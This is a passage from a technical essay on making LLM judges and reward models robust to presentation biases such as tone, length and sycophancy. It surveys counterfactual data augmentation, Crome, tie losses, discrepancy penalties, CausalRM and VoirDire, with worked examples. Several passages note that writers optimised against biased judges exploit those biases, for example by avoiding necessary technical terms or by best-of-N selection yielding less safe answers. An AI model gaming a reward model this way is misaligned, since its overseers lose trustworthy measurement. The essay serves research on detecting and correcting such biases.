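| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by about four points, but lowered it by seven on word replacements and by fourteen on negation, though the negation test had only 80 examples. Training on replacements of whole phrases, the broadest type of edit, transferred best. In another experiment, Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples, and accuracy on MNLI rose as they added more types of edit.

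The damage also depends on how much of the training data is edits. When edits made up only a tenth of 7,000 examples, training on insertions no longer hurt accuracy on word replacements (80.4%, against 79.9% without edits). But the benefit on insertions also shrank to less than one point.

A linear model makes the trade-off precise. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a text has three groups of features. The first two are reliable, but editors change only the first. The third is misleading because it correlates with the label in training but not in use. For a judge, the first group might be whether the dates are right, the second whether the conclusion follows from the reasons, and the third whether the tone is confident.

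Each feature equals its mean times y, plus noise with variance 1. The strength of a group is the sum of its squared means. The reliable features have a total strength of 1, and so do the misleading ones. Let p be the share of the reliable strength that belongs to the edited features. Least squares then gives each feature a weight proportional to its mean:

| Model | Edited reliable features | Unedited reliable features | Misleading features |
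|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Trained without edits | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Trained with incomplete edits | 1/(1 + p) | 0 | 0 |

The edits remove the misleading features because each of them appears equally often with both labels. They remove the unedited reliable features for exactly the same reason. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference between a model's score and the ideal model's score, on data where the misleading features no longer follow the label. This gives

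- error without edits = 1/6, or about 0.167
- error with incomplete edits = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

If the editors cover 30% of the reliable strength, the error with edits is 0.7/2.6, or 0.269, which is higher than without augmentation. If they cover 90%, the error is 0.1/3.8, or 0.026, which is much lower.

The two errors are equal at p = 0.5. Joshi and He's paper puts the threshold at about 0.767, but the proof in its appendix mistakenly sets the average product of edited and unedited reliable features to zero in the test data. Both follow the label, so they vary together. Restoring the product term gives the formula above. The correction matters for values of p between the two thresholds. At p = 0.6, by the published threshold, the edits would do harm, but the corrected error of 0.125 is lower than the error without edits.

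The 0.5 threshold applies only when the misleading features are as strong as the reliable ones. If they are q times as strong, the error without edits is q / (2(2 + q)), and edits help once p exceeds 1 / (1 + q). Edits must therefore cover more than a quarter of the reliable strength when the misleading features are three times as strong, and more than three quarters when they are one third as strong. This makes narrow edits riskiest when the judge had little wrong with it to begin with.

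### Choosing edits for a judge

Suppose a developer makes false arguments by changing a date or adding "not". The judge can tell the true and false versions apart by checking for dates and negations, without following the reasoning. It may then accept a version of the boiling-water argument that keeps both correct premises but concludes that water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain. That conclusion is false and does not follow from the premises, but the argument has no date or negation to check.

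A better set would include false premises, missing steps, conclusions that do not follow, and claims that go beyond their evidence. The developer can check for gaps by leaving one type of error out of training and testing the judge on it, as Joshi and He did with types of edit. This cannot reveal errors that nobody has thought of. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared asking a model to find errors in general, naming three types of error, and telling it to look specifically for missing premises. It concludes that whether such a checker catches an error depends partly on whether its operator already suspects errors of that type.

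Edits should also change labels in both directions. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell original film reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time, so editing leaves traces. This did little harm there, because workers had turned positive reviews negative and negative ones positive. But if a developer only corrupts true arguments, every edited argument is false, and the judge can learn to detect editing instead of error. The developer can remove that clue by also correcting false arguments, and can keep negation from becoming a clue by removing "not" as often as adding it.

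Looser rewrites are another way to add variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write new sentences that kept the things a film review mentioned, such as its plot devices, but had the opposite sentiment. Training with these sentences gave better results on most tests with reviews and posts from outside the film data than training with crowdworkers' minimal edits. The rewrites still had to resemble their originals fairly closely to be useful. Looser rewrites are also more likely to change tone and length along with the substance, so training a judge on them risks creating new links between presentation and truth.

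### Tests with language models in 2025 and 2026

Language models have made edits much cheaper to produce, but their quality depends on the task. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three open models edit texts in six languages to change a classifier's prediction. The edits succeeded 73% to 92% of the time on topic classification, but only 34% to 51% of the time on sentence pairs, where the editor has to change a logical relation. Some edits merely copied the original, and such flaws limited the gains from training on the edits. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, report substantial gains in accuracy and robustness from edits that a language model had revised repeatedly in response to feedback.

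Edits can also target reasoning directly. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, language models altered a finding or conclusion so that a paper's argument was no longer coherent. Annotators judged that 90% of these edits damaged the paper's soundness and that 79% were minimal. They disagreed most about edited conclusions, where adding a word like "significant" may or may not make a claim false.

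*Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026) reports the closest test to the judge of factual arguments. Singh used a language model to write 703 pairs of arguments, one valid and one fallacious, that differed as little as possible, and added them to the training data of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. On 300 samples from Reddit, the model then wrongly flagged 26.7% of valid arguments as fallacious, down from 64%. On data like the original training set, its F1 score (which combines missed fallacies and false alarms) rose by only 0.4 points, so an ordinary test would have shown almost no benefit. Two Llama models with carefully written prompts still had higher F1 scores (90% to 94%, against 85.9%), but with simple prompts they wrongly flagged 54% to 74% of the valid arguments.

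Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, made pairs of reasoning chains for judges that score each step. They took a formal logic chain that a program had verified and corrupted one step. For most types of error, the program then confirmed that the new step did not follow from the earlier ones. It also recalculated the later steps as if the error were true, so the rest of the chain stayed coherent. Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of individual steps correctly but identified the first error in only 82.5% of chains.

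Chi and Wang trained two small models on these pairs and used each to pick the best of eight answers to logic problems. Average scores rose from 0.528 to 0.591 with Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.567 to 0.615 with Qwen-2.5-7B. Transfer to mathematics was weak. Llama's F1 score for finding errors in mathematical solutions rose from 4.1 to 19.2, which is still low. Chi and Wang note that their templates may not cover the errors that language models make in open-ended reasoning, which is another case of the incomplete-edit problem.

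*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a more general test. The researchers trained judges based on Qwen3-8B for six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer is correct or contains invented information. For each training answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a second answer to the same question, intended to receive the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compared the two answers in both orders, and the researchers kept only the pairs for which it gave the intended verdict both times. The judges learned both to grade single answers and to say which answer in a pair met the criterion.

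The average F1 score on single answers was 90.4 with the pairs and 87.9 without them, and it rose on all six criteria.

| Criterion | Without pairs | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented information | 94.9 | 99.6 |
| Correctness | 94.5 | 97.7 |
| Sounding like an AI | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Criminal content | 89.4 | 91.3 |
| Tool parameters | 88.8 | 89.9 |
| Unsafe content | 88.6 | 89.6 |

Training on the pairs alone gave an average of 75.9, so the pairs were useful when added to ordinary examples but were not a good substitute for them. The judges scored higher on average than Gemini 3.6 Flash (78.6) and GPT-5.6 (76.1), but those models were given no examples of where the boundary between labels lies in each data set.

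The comparison does not resolve the objection that Huang and colleagues raised. The judges trained on pairs also had all the ordinary examples, so some of the gain may come from having more training data. A fair control would add the same number of new, unrelated answers instead. The test answers also came from the same sources as the training answers, so the results are weak evidence of how the judge would handle an unfamiliar kind of error.

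Training on artificial errors may not teach every skill, even if they cover all the errors a model makes naturally. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to teach models to correct their own mistakes by inserting artificial ones into their multiplication work. The artificial set included between 95% and 99% of the models' natural errors, but the training did not produce self-correction. Correcting one's own work is a different task from judging someone else's, so a judge might learn more from such data. A developer should still test the judge on errors that a model made naturally, because success on inserted errors would not show that it can catch natural ones.

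## Training judges and reward models to ignore presentation

Training on substance edits removes the benefit of relying on tone, but the training data never includes the same argument in two tones. Developers can train a judge to ignore tone more directly, though the methods do not all teach it the same thing. They can label the two versions a tie, label the embellished version the loser, penalise any statistical link between score and tone, or split the model's internal representation so that the score depends on only part of it.

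### What a tie label teaches

Let Δ be the reward of the preferred answer in a training pair minus the reward of the other. In this notation, the Bradley–Terry probability is σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), and the preference loss is

−log σ(Δ).

The loss is 0.127 if the preferred answer's reward is 2 higher than the other's, 0.693 if the two rewards are equal, and 2.127 if the preferred answer's reward is 2 lower. Training lowers the total loss, so it keeps increasing the preferred answer's reward relative to the other's.

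A neutral pair, such as the boiling-water argument in a plain and a confident tone, has no winner. Its tie loss is the average of the preference losses for the two possible winners:

tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

With equal rewards this is 0.693, the lowest possible loss, and with a gap of 2 in either direction it is (0.127 + 2.127) / 2, or about 1.127. A judge that gives every text the same reward also reaches the minimum, so neutral pairs are useful only alongside pairs that have a real winner. If the training software does not accept ties, the developer can get the same effect by entering each neutral pair twice, once with each text as the winner.

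Labelling the plain version as the winner trains the model to keep lowering the confident version's reward relative to the plain version's, even after the two are equal. The loss is again 0.693 when the rewards are equal, but it falls to 0.127 when the confident version is behind by 2, and keeps falling as the gap grows.

With either kind of label, the reward model still learns from the original votes too. Suppose people choose the confident version of an otherwise equal argument 80% of the time. A reward model fitted to these votes alone gives confidence a bonus of log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. The table shows the bonus after the developer adds more pairs that differ only in tone.

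| Added pairs per original pair | Bonus if the added pairs are ties | Bonus if the plain version always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.39 | +1.39 |
| 0.6 | +0.79 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.62 | −0.41 |
| 3 | +0.30 | −1.39 |

Ties shrink the bonus for confidence towards zero and never below it, but they cannot remove it while the biased votes remain. Labels that favour the less confident text remove the bonus at only one proportion, which depends on how biased the voters were. Above that proportion, the judge penalises confidence. The calculation assumes that the model has a single bonus for tone. A real model might detect the rewriter's style, learn to ignore tone in rewritten texts, and stay biased on ordinary ones.

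### How Crome builds its training pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduces Crome, a method from Google DeepMind that combines substance edits with ties. In its causal graph, the question shapes what the writer intends to say, and that intention and the writer's habits produce the answer. A few of the answer's attributes, such as accuracy, determine its quality, while many others, such as length, do not. The true reward depends only on the question and the quality attributes. As in the earlier graph for votes, the text causes the label.

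Crome builds its pairs in five steps from UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 comparisons in which GPT-4, not people, rated the answers:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a question and its answers and names five attributes that determine quality.
2. For each attribute, it improves a rejected answer or worsens a preferred one, changing as little else as possible. The better version is the winner.
3. The developers take two answers, original or rewritten, and place them under an unrelated question. They label this pair a tie.
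4. They discard pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles well.
5. They train on the original pairs and the surviving new ones.

One way to make the boiling-water argument less accurate is to replace "falls" with "rises". The original should beat the altered version when the question is about boiling water. If the question is how bees make honey, the pair is a tie because neither argument helps answer it.

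The unrelated question is meant to keep the reward model from learning from off-target changes. A rewrite that makes an answer less clear may also make it shorter, and the model could learn from such pairs to score short answers lower. When the same pair appears under an unrelated question, the model is trained to give no reward for the difference in length.

The filter keeps a pair with a winner only if the ordinary model gives that winner less than an 80% chance of being better. It keeps a tie only if the ordinary model gives one answer more than a 70% chance. Crome starts with about eleven new pairs for each original pair, and the final training set is about 3.5 times the original size, so the filter keeps fewer than a quarter of the new pairs.

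This filter concentrates training on the model's errors, but also on the rewriter's errors. Suppose that 5 of 100 rewrites have the wrong label and the ordinary model disagrees with all five, while it agrees with the correct labels on 76 of the other 95. The filter then keeps 24 rewrites, of which 5 (21%) have the wrong label. This makes Crome's separate checks on the rewrites more important.

The total loss is

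preference loss on pairs with a winner + λ × tie loss on neutral pairs,

with λ = 1 in the experiments. The published formula subtracts the tie term, which would reward large gaps. This must be a misprint, since the accompanying text explains that the term should bring the gaps close to zero.

### What Crome improved

The main test was RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Accuracy was up to 5.4 percentage points higher on average, and up to 13.2 points higher on safety, than with RRM, an earlier method that also adds answers from other questions to the training data. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs for models built on Gemma-2-9B that read both answers together and pick one.

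| | Ordinary model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Hard chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| **Average** | **81.2%** | **82.5%** | **87.8%** |

Reinforcement learning usually needs a model that scores each answer separately. For such models, Crome beat RRM by an average of only 2.0 points with Gemma-2-9B, and its accuracy on hard chat was 3.3 points lower. The average gains with two other base models were 2.6 and 5.5 points.

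Some of the improvement probably comes from what Gemini learned about good answers in training. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote the pairs, the gain over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points.

reWordBench tests robustness more directly, by applying edits such as paraphrases, typing errors and stray punctuation to the RewardBench pairs. One edit adds the comment "bad" after every line of a correct program. The benchmark was not public, so the Crome team rebuilt it from its description. Crome picked the better answer 72.7% of the time, against 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for the ordinary model, and it beat both on 21 of 23 edits.

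Much of that lead existed before the edits. By the published calculation, Crome lost 19.8% of its RewardBench accuracy and RRM lost 21.5%, though the average scores imply a smaller loss for Crome, about 17%. Crome is therefore more robust than RRM, but by less than the 8-point difference suggests. On new pairs from UltraFeedback, Crome was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model (74.0% against 74.6%), as expected if it had stopped using some clues that work only on the training data.

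The researchers also used the models for best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks one. GPT-4 then compared the picks.

| N | Crome's pick better | RRM's pick better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.0% | 14.1% | 57.8% |
| 32 | 45.5% | 22.0% | 32.5% |

GPT-4 may have its own biases about presentation, so a safety test with a separate classifier is a useful second measure. With 32 answers to choose from, harmful requests succeeded 39.4% of the time with Crome, 41.7% with RRM and 42.1% with the ordinary model, while refusals of harmless requests were about equally rare. With two answers, all three success rates were between 32% and 33%. Choosing from more answers therefore made the chosen answers less safe under every model, though least under Crome. These results don't show what would happen if a writer were trained against Crome, which would put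 more pressure on its weaknesses.

### Doing without a list of spurious attributes

The Crome paper presents the method as needing no list of the attributes a judge should ignore, which is an advantage over methods that can only correct named biases. However, Crome does need a list of the attributes that count, and it implicitly treats any attribute left off that list as one to ignore.

In one published example, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the model lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the quality attributes. Format is reasonable here because the user asked for a table. But whenever the model lists format, the judge would be trained to respond to it, even if the developer wanted the judge to ignore formatting. A developer can check for this by reading a sample of the lists before training.

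The ties also teach less than full invariance. Consider a reward model with the rule

reward = relevance × (quality + 2 if the tone is confident).

When the answers are paired with an unrelated question, relevance is 0 and every answer gets the same reward, so the tie loss is as low as possible. When they are paired with the right question, relevance is 1 and confidence still earns 2 points. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* similarly says the ties are meant to teach that bullet points should earn a reward only if the content is relevant. A judge could learn this and still favour bullet points in every relevant answer.

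Ties under the original question rule this out, but they require rewriting answers. The team tried two versions. One paraphrases an answer, which risks changing its meaning, and ties the paraphrase with the original. The other rewrites a rejected answer to match the substance of the preferred one while keeping the rejected answer's style, then ties the rewrite with the preferred answer. Adding any kind of tie improved average results over substance edits alone. Ties under unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, and ties between answers of matching substance did best on reWordBench. This fits the argument above, since reWordBench changes the presentation of relevant answers.

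The paper also proves a theorem about learning from substance edits. The theorem assumes that every attribute is either present or absent, that the true reward depends on a few quality attributes and pairs of them, and that each edit flips one quality attribute perfectly. Under these assumptions, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes, so a judge could ignore thousands of them without anyone naming them.

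The theorem also assumes that changing a quality attribute never changes a spurious one. Under that assumption, tone is the same in both versions of every edited pair, and the learning rule, which keeps weights small, gives tone by itself no weight. But Crome needs ties because real rewrites do change spurious attributes, so the theorem describes an ideal case in which the ties would be unnecessary. It also leaves out the original comparisons, from which the model still learns whatever biases GPT-4 had as a rater.

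### When the embellished answer always loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues used labels that disfavored embellishment to correct the biases they had measured in four reward models. Part of the bias came from the training data. In a sample of it, when only one of two answers used a structured format such as a list, people preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. The models then exaggerated such patterns. On rewritten pairs, the correlation between having more of an attribute and being preferred averaged +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people.

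To correct this, they took training pairs in which neither answer had the attribute and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They left the preferred answer unchanged and kept it as the winner. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each attribute, added some ordinary conversations for two of the attributes, and trained each model further.

On average, disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs. The difference between how often models and people chose the embellished version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The table gives the changes by attribute, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

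| Attribute | How often models chose more of it | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

The aversion is clearest for jargon. Before retraining, the models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected of an indifferent judge. Afterwards they chose it about 22% of the time. This is close to the human rate of 20.9%, so the retraining succeeded if the target is human preference, but not if the target is truth, because nearly indifferent judges became strongly biased against technical language. A writer trained against such a judge would learn to avoid technical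 terms even where they are needed.

For structure and sycophancy, the models already chose the embellished version no more often than people did. Retraining made them choose it even less often, and their disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, which the training loss would be expected to cause. However, the intervals for both attributes include zero, so chance could also explain the increases.

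The aversion might have been stronger if the pairs had differed only in the attribute, but here the winner was usually also the better answer. If its quality already puts it 2 points ahead, the loss pushes against the embellishment only about a quarter as hard as it would between equally good answers (0.12 against 0.50). That pressure never disappears, though, and a developer can't predict its effect on the judge without testing.

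Retraining on several attributes together gave similar results. With 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, the share of long versions chosen fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, and RewardBench accuracy fell by about 0.9 points. For judging truth, 45.2% is closer to the ideal than the human rate of 33.7%. A model's final preference depends on how many pairs it sees and how long it trains, so the developer should measure the preference during training and stop when it reaches the target.

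### Penalising the link between score and attribute

Wang and colleagues add the discrepancy penalty described earlier to the preference loss. The penalty requires no rewritten texts, but the developer has to name the attribute and measure it in every answer. Their conditional penalty compares scores among preferred answers and, separately, among rejected ones.

The marginal penalty suits real votes better, because conditioning on a vote creates a link between substance and presentation. But it can still do harm if, for example, the stronger chatbots in a data set wrote the longer answers, because an invariant judge should then score long answers higher on average.

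The experiments mostly fit this reasoning. In the sycophancy test described earlier, the label determined which answers received the flattering phrase, and the conditional penalty worked better. For a discrimination test, the researchers selected 35,567 conversations that mentioned age, gender or race from Anthropic's real human preference data. They sorted these into 60 groups, then asked the trained writers to make decisions about people, such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant, and measured how much each characteristic affected the decision.

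| Reward model | Group stated | Group implied by a name | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.018 | 0.224 | 0.121 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.158 | 0.084 |
| Marginal penalty | 0.009 | 0.107 | 0.058 |

Lower scores mean less discrimination. The marginal penalty did better overall, as expected from the causal direction of votes. Neither penalty changed the general quality of answers much. Each result is a single score without an interval, so the ranking of the two penalties is uncertain.

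Sentiment classification gave less consistent results. The training data linked each positive review to a particular topic, such as food, and the models had to classify reviews with and without that topic. The table averages their accuracy over both kinds of review and three topics per data set.

| Reviews | Ordinary | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70% | 97% | 98% |
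| Amazon shoes | 63% | 62% | 83% |
| Films | 74% | 88% | 59% |

In theory the conditional penalty suits all three, but it did best on two of them. Its weight was 0.3 on films and 0.1 on the others, which supports the earlier suspicion that the penalty was too strong on films.

Choosing the weight can take many training runs. In a test on length, Wang and colleagues trained 60 writers, one for each combination of three ways of grouping answers by length, five penalty weights and four settings for training the writer. These generally won more comparisons than 56 writers trained with an ordinary reward model and various direct penalties on length. As the discrepancy penalty grew stronger, the reward model ranked shorter answers higher. That reduces a bias towards long answers, but checking that it doesn't create a bias towards short ones would require counterfactual pairs.

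### Splitting the internal representation

CausalRM, by Yang and colleagues, requires neither rewritten texts nor a named attribute. An ordinary reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and calculates the reward from the whole list. CausalRM first converts this list into two shorter ones, one of 128 numbers meant to hold what matters for the reward and one of 512 meant to hold everything else. It then calculates the reward from the 128 numbers alone.

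Several training signals are meant to sort information into the right list:

- The preference loss makes the 128 numbers useful for predicting votes.
- A reconstruction loss requires the two lists together to reproduce the original representation, so that neither becomes empty.
- A penalty limits how much information each list carries.
- A small extra model, the adversary, tries to predict votes from the 512 numbers. Training adjusts the adversary to succeed and the rest of the system to make it fail.

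The adversary removes from the 512 numbers anything that predicts votes. If voters favour confident answers, tone predicts votes too, so the adversary would push it out of the 512 numbers. The reconstruction loss would then encourage the system to store tone among the 128 numbers that determine the reward. Only the limit on information works against this, and only if tone adds little to the prediction. In principle, then, the method separates what predicts votes from what does not, rather than substance from presentation.

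Yang and colleagues prove that a model can recover the part that matters, up to a relabelling, if the data come from several environments in which presentation varies enough and the learned representation has the same distribution in all of them. But CausalRM's training loss doesn't use environments, so the proof doesn't guarantee that training will correctly separate that part from presentation.

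CausalRM nevertheless did better than an ordinary reward model in tests. On mathematics problems, it chose the correct solution in 70.1% of pairs like the training data, against 67.9% for the ordinary model, and in 85.6% of pairs from other sources, against 83.0%. On conversations, the figures were 72.3% against 70.6% for pairs like the training data, and 62.3% against 59.7% for pairs from other sources. Models trained against CausalRM on mathematics answered 74.0% of familiar kinds of problem correctly, compared with 67.8% for those trained against the ordinary model.

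To test reliance on a stock phrase, the researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase appeared before 30% of each group. The table compares the accuracy of different methods on this test. Two of the methods, ODIN and the discrepancy penalty, are designed for known attributes. ODIN gives the unwanted attribute a separate output.

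| Reward model | Familiar conversations | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| Discrepancy penalty | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | 61.2% |

The phrase lowered CausalRM's accuracy on familiar conversations by 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary model. Removing the adversary lowered CausalRM's accuracy on these conversations from 70.6% to 67.3%, and removing both limits on information lowered it to 46.0%. The limits therefore seem to account for most of its resistance to the phrase, as expected from the argument about tone. But the phrase's influence was easy to remove, because relying on the phrase gave the wrong answer in many training pairs. A bias that nearly all voters shared would be harder to remove.

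The researchers checked sensitivity to length by grouping correct mathematical solutions by length and comparing the average reward in each group. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the discrepancy penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. Using only correct solutions is sensible, because difficult problems may lead to both longer solutions and more errors. But equal averages do not show that a short and a long version of the same solution would get the same reward.

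To test whether the reward models respond to substance, they took solutions to 700 problems and replaced the correct final answer with a wrong one, leaving the reasoning unchanged. CausalRM lowered the reward 86.1% of the time and the ordinary model 65.0%. When they instead replaced a wrong answer with a correct one, the reward rose 86.6% and 63.7% of the time, respectively. CausalRM's reward moved in the right direction much more often than the ordinary model's, but it still failed to do so for about one change in seven.

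The extra parts lengthen training only slightly, from 6.2 hours to 6.5. Yang and colleagues draw their causal graph from the text to the reward, which suits votes. The independence condition they aim for also matches the signature for votes without selection. But because the model is not told which features are irrelevant, training does not enforce that signature for tone, length or any other particular attribute.

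### Choosing a training method

The choice depends mainly on whether the developer can name the attribute and rewrite texts to change it. In the table, a tone pair is the same argument written once in a plain tone and once in a confident tone, with each version placed under the question it answers. All test pairs should come from questions that were not in the training data.

| Method | What the developer must know | Main cost | Pairs that would reveal failure |
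|---|---|---|---|
| Ties under the original question | The attribute, and how to change it alone | Rewriting and checking texts | Tone pairs with phrases of certainty that training did not use |
| Crome, with ties under unrelated questions | Which qualities should count | About ten rewrites per original pair, before filtering | Tone pairs, since the ties never cover relevant answers |
| Labels against embellishment | The attribute, and how strong the bias is | 500 to 1,000 rewrites per attribute, and tests during training | Tone pairs on which the judge chooses the plain version well over half the time |
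| Discrepancy penalty | The attribute's value in every text, and how the labels arose | Many training runs to set the penalty's weight | Tone pairs, since group averages can hide changes in both directions |
| CausalRM | No particular attribute, but votes must not depend heavily on presentation | Little extra computing, but several weights to set | Tone pairs in a style that voters favoured |

Every method also needs a test on substance pairs, preferably with a plain true argument against a confident false one.

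For the judge of factual arguments, it makes sense to start with ties under the original question, because tone is easy to name and fairly easy to change, and the tie loss trains for exactly the equality that defines invariance. Adding pairs of true and false arguments, with each tone equally common on both sides, keeps the judge sensitive to truth. A penalty makes more sense for an attribute such as length, which is easy to measure but hard to change without changing something else. If the developer doesn't know which attributes the judge exploits, Crome or CausalRM may reduce several biases at once. The developer can then audit the judge to find which biases remain and need their own neutral pairs.

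## Correcting judges without retraining them

A developer often cannot retrain a judge, for instance because it runs on another company's servers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses the term *inference-time* for methods that leave the judge's parameters alone and change its input or adjust its scores. A simple one shows the judge two answers in both orders and combines the results. Yin and colleagues propose two methods that need only the prompt. One warns the judge about a particular bias, and the other asks it to check its first verdict for bias and then decide again. Two further methods from 2026 use counterfactual pairs. VoirDire recombines the scores of several judges, and the other changes the activations inside a single judge.

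### Why more judges are not enough

Averaging several judges removes only the errors they do not share. If the errors of any two judges have correlation r, a panel of k judges carries as much evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39, so its nine judges were worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the correlation was 0.21 and ten judges were worth about 3.5, even when all ten agreed. By the formula, no number of such judges could be worth more than 1/r, or about five.

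Mixing different models helps somewhat because their errors are less correlated. The average error correlation between different models was 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in their random seed. Repeated votes from one model help least. The errors of the repeated Qwen3 votes in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

These figures do not show how much of the shared error comes from presentation, since judges may also fail together on hard questions.

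### Why agreement cannot identify quality

The theorem by Shin and Sala mentioned earlier, that scores alone cannot reveal which shared pattern is quality, uses a model in which the panel's scores are

x = uq + vc,

where q is the quality of an answer, c is a nuisance feature such as length, and u and v list how strongly each judge responds to them. The lists are perpendicular and of equal size, and q and c are independent, normally distributed and equally variable.

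Suppose a panel has four judges. Judges 1 and 2 always agree, as do judges 3 and 4, but the two pairs are unrelated. At least three explanations fit this pattern, up to a common scale.

| Judges 1 and 2 report | Judges 3 and 4 report | Best guide to quality |
|---|---|---|
| q | c | Judges 1 and 2 |
| c | q | Judges 3 and 4 |
| (q + c)/√2 | (q − c)/√2 | The average of all four |

All three produce the same distribution of scores, so more data would not distinguish them. The general proof shows that rotating u and v together by any angle leaves the distribution unchanged. This proof depends on the normal distribution. With other distributions, statistical methods can sometimes separate the two patterns, but they cannot identify which one is quality.

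Lengthening the answers without changing their quality distinguishes the three explanations. Only judges 3 and 4 change their scores under the first explanation, only judges 1 and 2 do under the second, and the scores of the two pairs move in opposite directions under the third.

### How VoirDire works

VoirDire takes its name from the questioning of prospective jurors. The same judges score a sample of original texts and rewrites of them, and for each pair

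Δ = scores of the rewrite − scores of the original.

Δ has one entry per judge. The shifts form a matrix

G = average of ΔΔᵀ over all pairs,

whose diagonal holds each judge's average squared shift. The other entries show which judges move together. Shin and Sala do not subtract the average shift first, because a judge that always adds a point for formatting is biased even though its shift never varies.

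A direction here is a set of proportions in which the judges' scores move together. The leading direction of G is the one along which the rewrites move the scores most, and its eigenvalue, λ_max, measures how much. VoirDire damps each set of scores x along the sensitive directions:

x̃ = x − αGx / λ_max.

Nothing changes when α = 0, but when α = 1 the leading direction disappears and a direction with a quarter of the leading eigenvalue shrinks by a quarter.

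Finally, VoirDire chooses one weight per judge, w, to maximise

Var(wᵀx̃) / (wᵀGw + ρ‖w‖²),

and the panel's score is wᵀx̃. The numerator is the variation between different items, and wᵀGw is the sensitivity to rewrites. A larger ρ makes that sensitivity matter less. The formula rewards any variation between items, including variation due to a bias that no rewrite tested.

### Two judges, two outcomes

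Suppose two judges give an argument the scores (6, 8), and a confident rewrite raises only judge 1's score, by one point. Then Δ = (1, 0), and

G / λ_max = [1 0; 0 0],

with a semicolon between the rows. Full damping turns (6, 8) into (0, 8). The panel now depends entirely on judge 2, and anything judge 1 knew about the argument is lost.

If the rewrite raises both scores by one point, Δ = (1, 1), and

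G / λ_max = [½ ½; ½ ½].

Full damping then subtracts the two judges' average from each score, so (6, 8) becomes (−1, 1). An argument with scores of (1, 3) also becomes (−1, 1), although both judges scored it five points lower. The subtracted average may have held most of the information about quality.

Weaker damping can preserve it. Let each judge's scores have a variance of 5 and a correlation of 0.8 with the other's, and let ρ = 1. The scores then have a variance of 9 along the shared level and 1 along the difference between the judges, and the rewrites have an eigenvalue of 2 along the shared level. VoirDire compares two ratios:

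- shared level: 9(1 − α)² / (2 + 1)
- difference: 1 / (0 + 1) = 1.

At α = 0.25 the first ratio is 1.69, so VoirDire averages the judges. At α = 0.5 the ratio is 0.75, so VoirDire scores arguments by how much the judges disagree about them, which may be unrelated to quality.

Shin and Sala prove that accurate damping leaves quality intact if quality and the nuisance feature move the scores in perpendicular directions. The second example breaks that condition if both judges also respond equally to quality. The method works best when judges differ in how much presentation sways them. If a confident tone adds 2 points to judge 1's score and 1 point to judge 2's, while better reasons add the same amount to both, then

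2 × judge 2 − judge 1

cancels the effect of tone and keeps the effect of reasons, though it magnifies random errors. With only one judge there is nothing to cancel, and damping merely multiplies every score by 1 − α.

### Results on twelve datasets

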